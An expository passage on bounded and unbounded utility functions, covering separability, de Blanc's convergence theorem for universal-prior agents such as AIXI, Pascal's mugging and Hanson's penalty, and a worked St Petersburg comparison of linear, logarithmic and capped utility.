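Separability is consistent with dominance if it applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This restricted form, together with compensation, makes the agent reckless. But full separability, together with a few modest assumptions, rules out recklessness. The argument from distant galaxies therefore supports unbounded utility only if we accept separability for finite gambles and reject it for infinite ones. Russell doubts there is a good reason to do so, since the idea that distant events are irrelevant seems to apply equally to both.

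An agent that bounds its utility has a choice about which principle to lose.

| Where the ceiling applies | What the agent keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| to total welfare | impartiality | anteriority and separability |
| to each region separately | separability between regions | impartiality |
| to a weighted sum of everyone's bounded welfare, with weights that have a finite total | anteriority and separability | impartiality |

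Suppose utility is n/(n + 1000) for n happy lives here plus m/(m + 1000) for m happy lives in another galaxy. If that galaxy already has a million happy lives, no number of extra lives there can make up for having no happy lives here instead of two, because the galaxy's term is already close to its upper limit of 1.

An exponential function offers a compromise. Russell considers an agent whose utility for n happy lives is −2^(−n). Adding ten lives that exist whatever the agent does divides the utility of every option by 1,024, so the ranking stays the same. Even if the agent doesn't know how many people lived in ancient Egypt, it can ignore them, provided that their number is independent of the results of its choice. But the agent can ignore unaffected bad lives in the same way only if the function is unbounded below. If each bad life counts as −1 happy lives, ten of them have a utility of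 −1,024. A gamble that creates n bad lives with probability 1/2ⁿ then creates only two on average, but its expected utility is −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which diverges to negative infinity.

Ignoring a known background therefore has a drawback. For finite gambles, an unbounded total satisfies more of these principles than a capped one, but it does worse if the future itself is an infinite gamble.

### Artificial agents that learn

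A universal prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. Simpler environments get more, because each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment roughly halves its probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Marcus Hutter later used it to define AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent can achieve higher expected reward under the same prior, although no computer could run AIXI exactly.

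Such an agent considers so many possibilities that it cannot use expected utility to rank its options if its utility function is computable and unbounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that, for a utility function that a program can compute, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to agents that repeatedly act and observe, and whose utility depends on everything they will ever observe. If the utility function is computable and unbounded above, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) has infinite or undefined expected utility. If the function is also unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

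The proof works as follows.

1. Number all computer programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. No computable function f can keep up with B. If f(n) plus some constant c were always larger than B(n), someone could write a program that finds its own place m in the list and prints f(m) + c. B(m) would then be at least f(m) + c, which is a contradiction.
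2. Turn each program that prints a number into an environment. The environment first reproduces everything the agent has observed so far. It then runs the program to get a number N, searches for observations worth at least N, and shows them to the agent whatever it does. The search succeeds because utility is computable and has no ceiling.
3. The environment is only a fixed piece of code longer than the original program. The prior therefore gives it a probability above some positive limit that a program can calculate.
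4. By step 1, the utilities grow faster than these probabilities can shrink. Infinitely many of the environments have a utility greater than 1 divided by their probability, so each adds more than 1 to expected utility.
5. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

For example, a program needs only about 20 characters, or 160 bits, to describe 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The prior gives a program of this length a probability of very roughly one in 10⁴⁸, which is vastly larger than 1 divided by the number it describes. More evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit everything the agent has seen and become more probable whenever it rules out other hypotheses.

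Real agents don't use a universal prior, and a computer can consider only finitely many hypotheses at a time, so every sum it computes is finite. But an agent that examines longer and longer programs will keep finding ones that each add more than 1 to the expected utility of an option, so its decision may depend on when it stops.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this problem. The agent could care about something other than its observations, although a similar theorem might still apply. It could consider fewer environments, but it would then need to be certain that the others are impossible. It could have a utility function that no program can calculate, but then it could not use that function. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's observations, which is unbounded but can have a finite expected value. Finally, the agent could have a bounded utility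 function, which de Blanc calls perhaps the simplest option.

### Making huge payoffs improbable

Another proposal is to change the prior so that larger payoffs are correspondingly less probable. This addresses a problem that Yudkowsky described in 2007 and called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. The number of people can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks, so an agent that multiplies the two will pay.

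The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to treat the threat as less credible as the number grows. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. The prior chance of being that person should therefore be about 1/N, and saving N lives with that probability is worth about one life, however large N is. Applying a penalty like this to every hypothesis makes expected utility finite. Dividing each hypothesis's probability by its payoff limits its contribution to its original probability, and those probabilities add up to at most 1.

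Yudkowsky objected that such an agent would refuse to believe strong evidence. Suppose someone claims that the agent can save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and offers tests, each of which a false claim would pass only once in a thousand times. Starting from odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, the agent needs 34 successful tests before it thinks the claim is probably true. If the number of lives is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, it needs more than 10⁹⁹ tests, so nobody could ever convince it, even if the claim were true.

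The penalty doesn't make the agent cautious either. After one successful test, the chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives is about one in 10⁹⁷, which is worth 1,000 lives in expectation, so the agent would give up 900 lives for a claim it still considers almost certainly false.

Hanson's reason also applies only to people's power over others, so an agent can't use it to doubt, for example, that its own life could be extremely long. A penalty on every large payoff would have to depend on what the agent values. An agent that wants paper clips and another that wants staples could then see the same evidence and disagree about which of the two a distant factory makes. A rule for forming beliefs that allows this is hard to defend.

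De Blanc's theorem limits the proposal further. It still applies to the new prior if a program can calculate a positive lower bound on each hypothesis's probability, so a penalty that works must push probabilities below every such bound. To apply that penalty exactly, the agent would need to know how much utility each program will eventually produce, and no general method can determine even whether a program will ever stop.

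### Ceilings in recent work on AI

Standard definitions of AIXI avoid the problem by limiting the reward. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes a version in which each reward lies between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets the agent pursue goals other than reward. To guarantee that a best policy exists, it requires utility to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Because the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, continuity implies that utility is bounded above and below, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. If utility were unbounded, there would be an infinite history that, after any number of steps,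 could still continue in ways that give arbitrarily high or arbitrarily low utility, so utility could not be continuous at that history. For example, the total number of paper clips an agent will ever see is not a continuous function, because two histories can agree for a million steps and still end with totals that differ by any amount.

An upper bound on utility doesn't by itself guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time it presses. Utility never exceeds 1, but no policy is best, because pressing one step later always earns more and never pressing earns nothing.

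When an agent can create other agents, a lower bound on utility matters as much as an upper bound. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that design their successors. If the programs' fitness converges to the highest level they can reach, and average utility is a bounded, continuous function of fitness, then expected utility converges too. Without a lower bound on utility, even a small chance of a single catastrophic program could drive expected utility to minus infinity.

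These results give designers a strong reason to bound an agent's utility function both above and below. A designer can choose the function before the agent exists, whereas a person may have to revise deeply held values to adopt a bounded one. The designer also doesn't need to predict every hypothesis the agent will consider in order to bound its utility.

### One decision under three functions

A foundation has 100 million euros. It can keep the money or exchange all of it for a share in a venture that returns 2 million with probability 1/2, 4 million with probability 1/4, 8 million with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. The foundation might value every euro equally, have logarithmic utility, or value every euro equally up to 10 billion and ignore anything above that.

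The agent then learns of a one-in-a-million chance that the venture is much better than it seemed. In that case, the venture returns e^(2ⁿ) million euros with probability 1/2ⁿ.

| Utility | Value of the venture as first described | Value after the news | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | more than any sure sum | more than any sure sum | exchange both times |
| logarithmic | 4 million | more than any sure sum | keep, then exchange |
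| capped | 14.2 million | 14.2 million | keep both times |

With the cap, the first 13 possible returns each add 1 million to the venture's value, and the larger ones add about 1.2 million in total. The news adds less than 2,000 euros. Before the news, the logarithm gives an equally sensible answer. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), a paper on microeconomics and active inference (a theory of how agents perceive and act), still presents the logarithm as the way to resolve the St Petersburg paradox. But the logarithm works only while the foundation is certain that the returns don't grow faster.

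The same differences appear if every game has a maximum number of tosses. With linear utility, the foundation exchanges its money once the original game allows more than 100 tosses, so events with a probability below one in 10³⁰ determine its decision. With logarithmic utility, it exchanges its money once the improved game allows about 3.2 million tosses, and the events that determine its decision have a probability below one in 10^900,000.

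With the cap, only a change to events with a total probability of at least 0.86% could make the foundation give up its 100 million. A higher cap gives less protection, and if it were above 2⁹⁹ million euros, the foundation would make the exchange even before the news.
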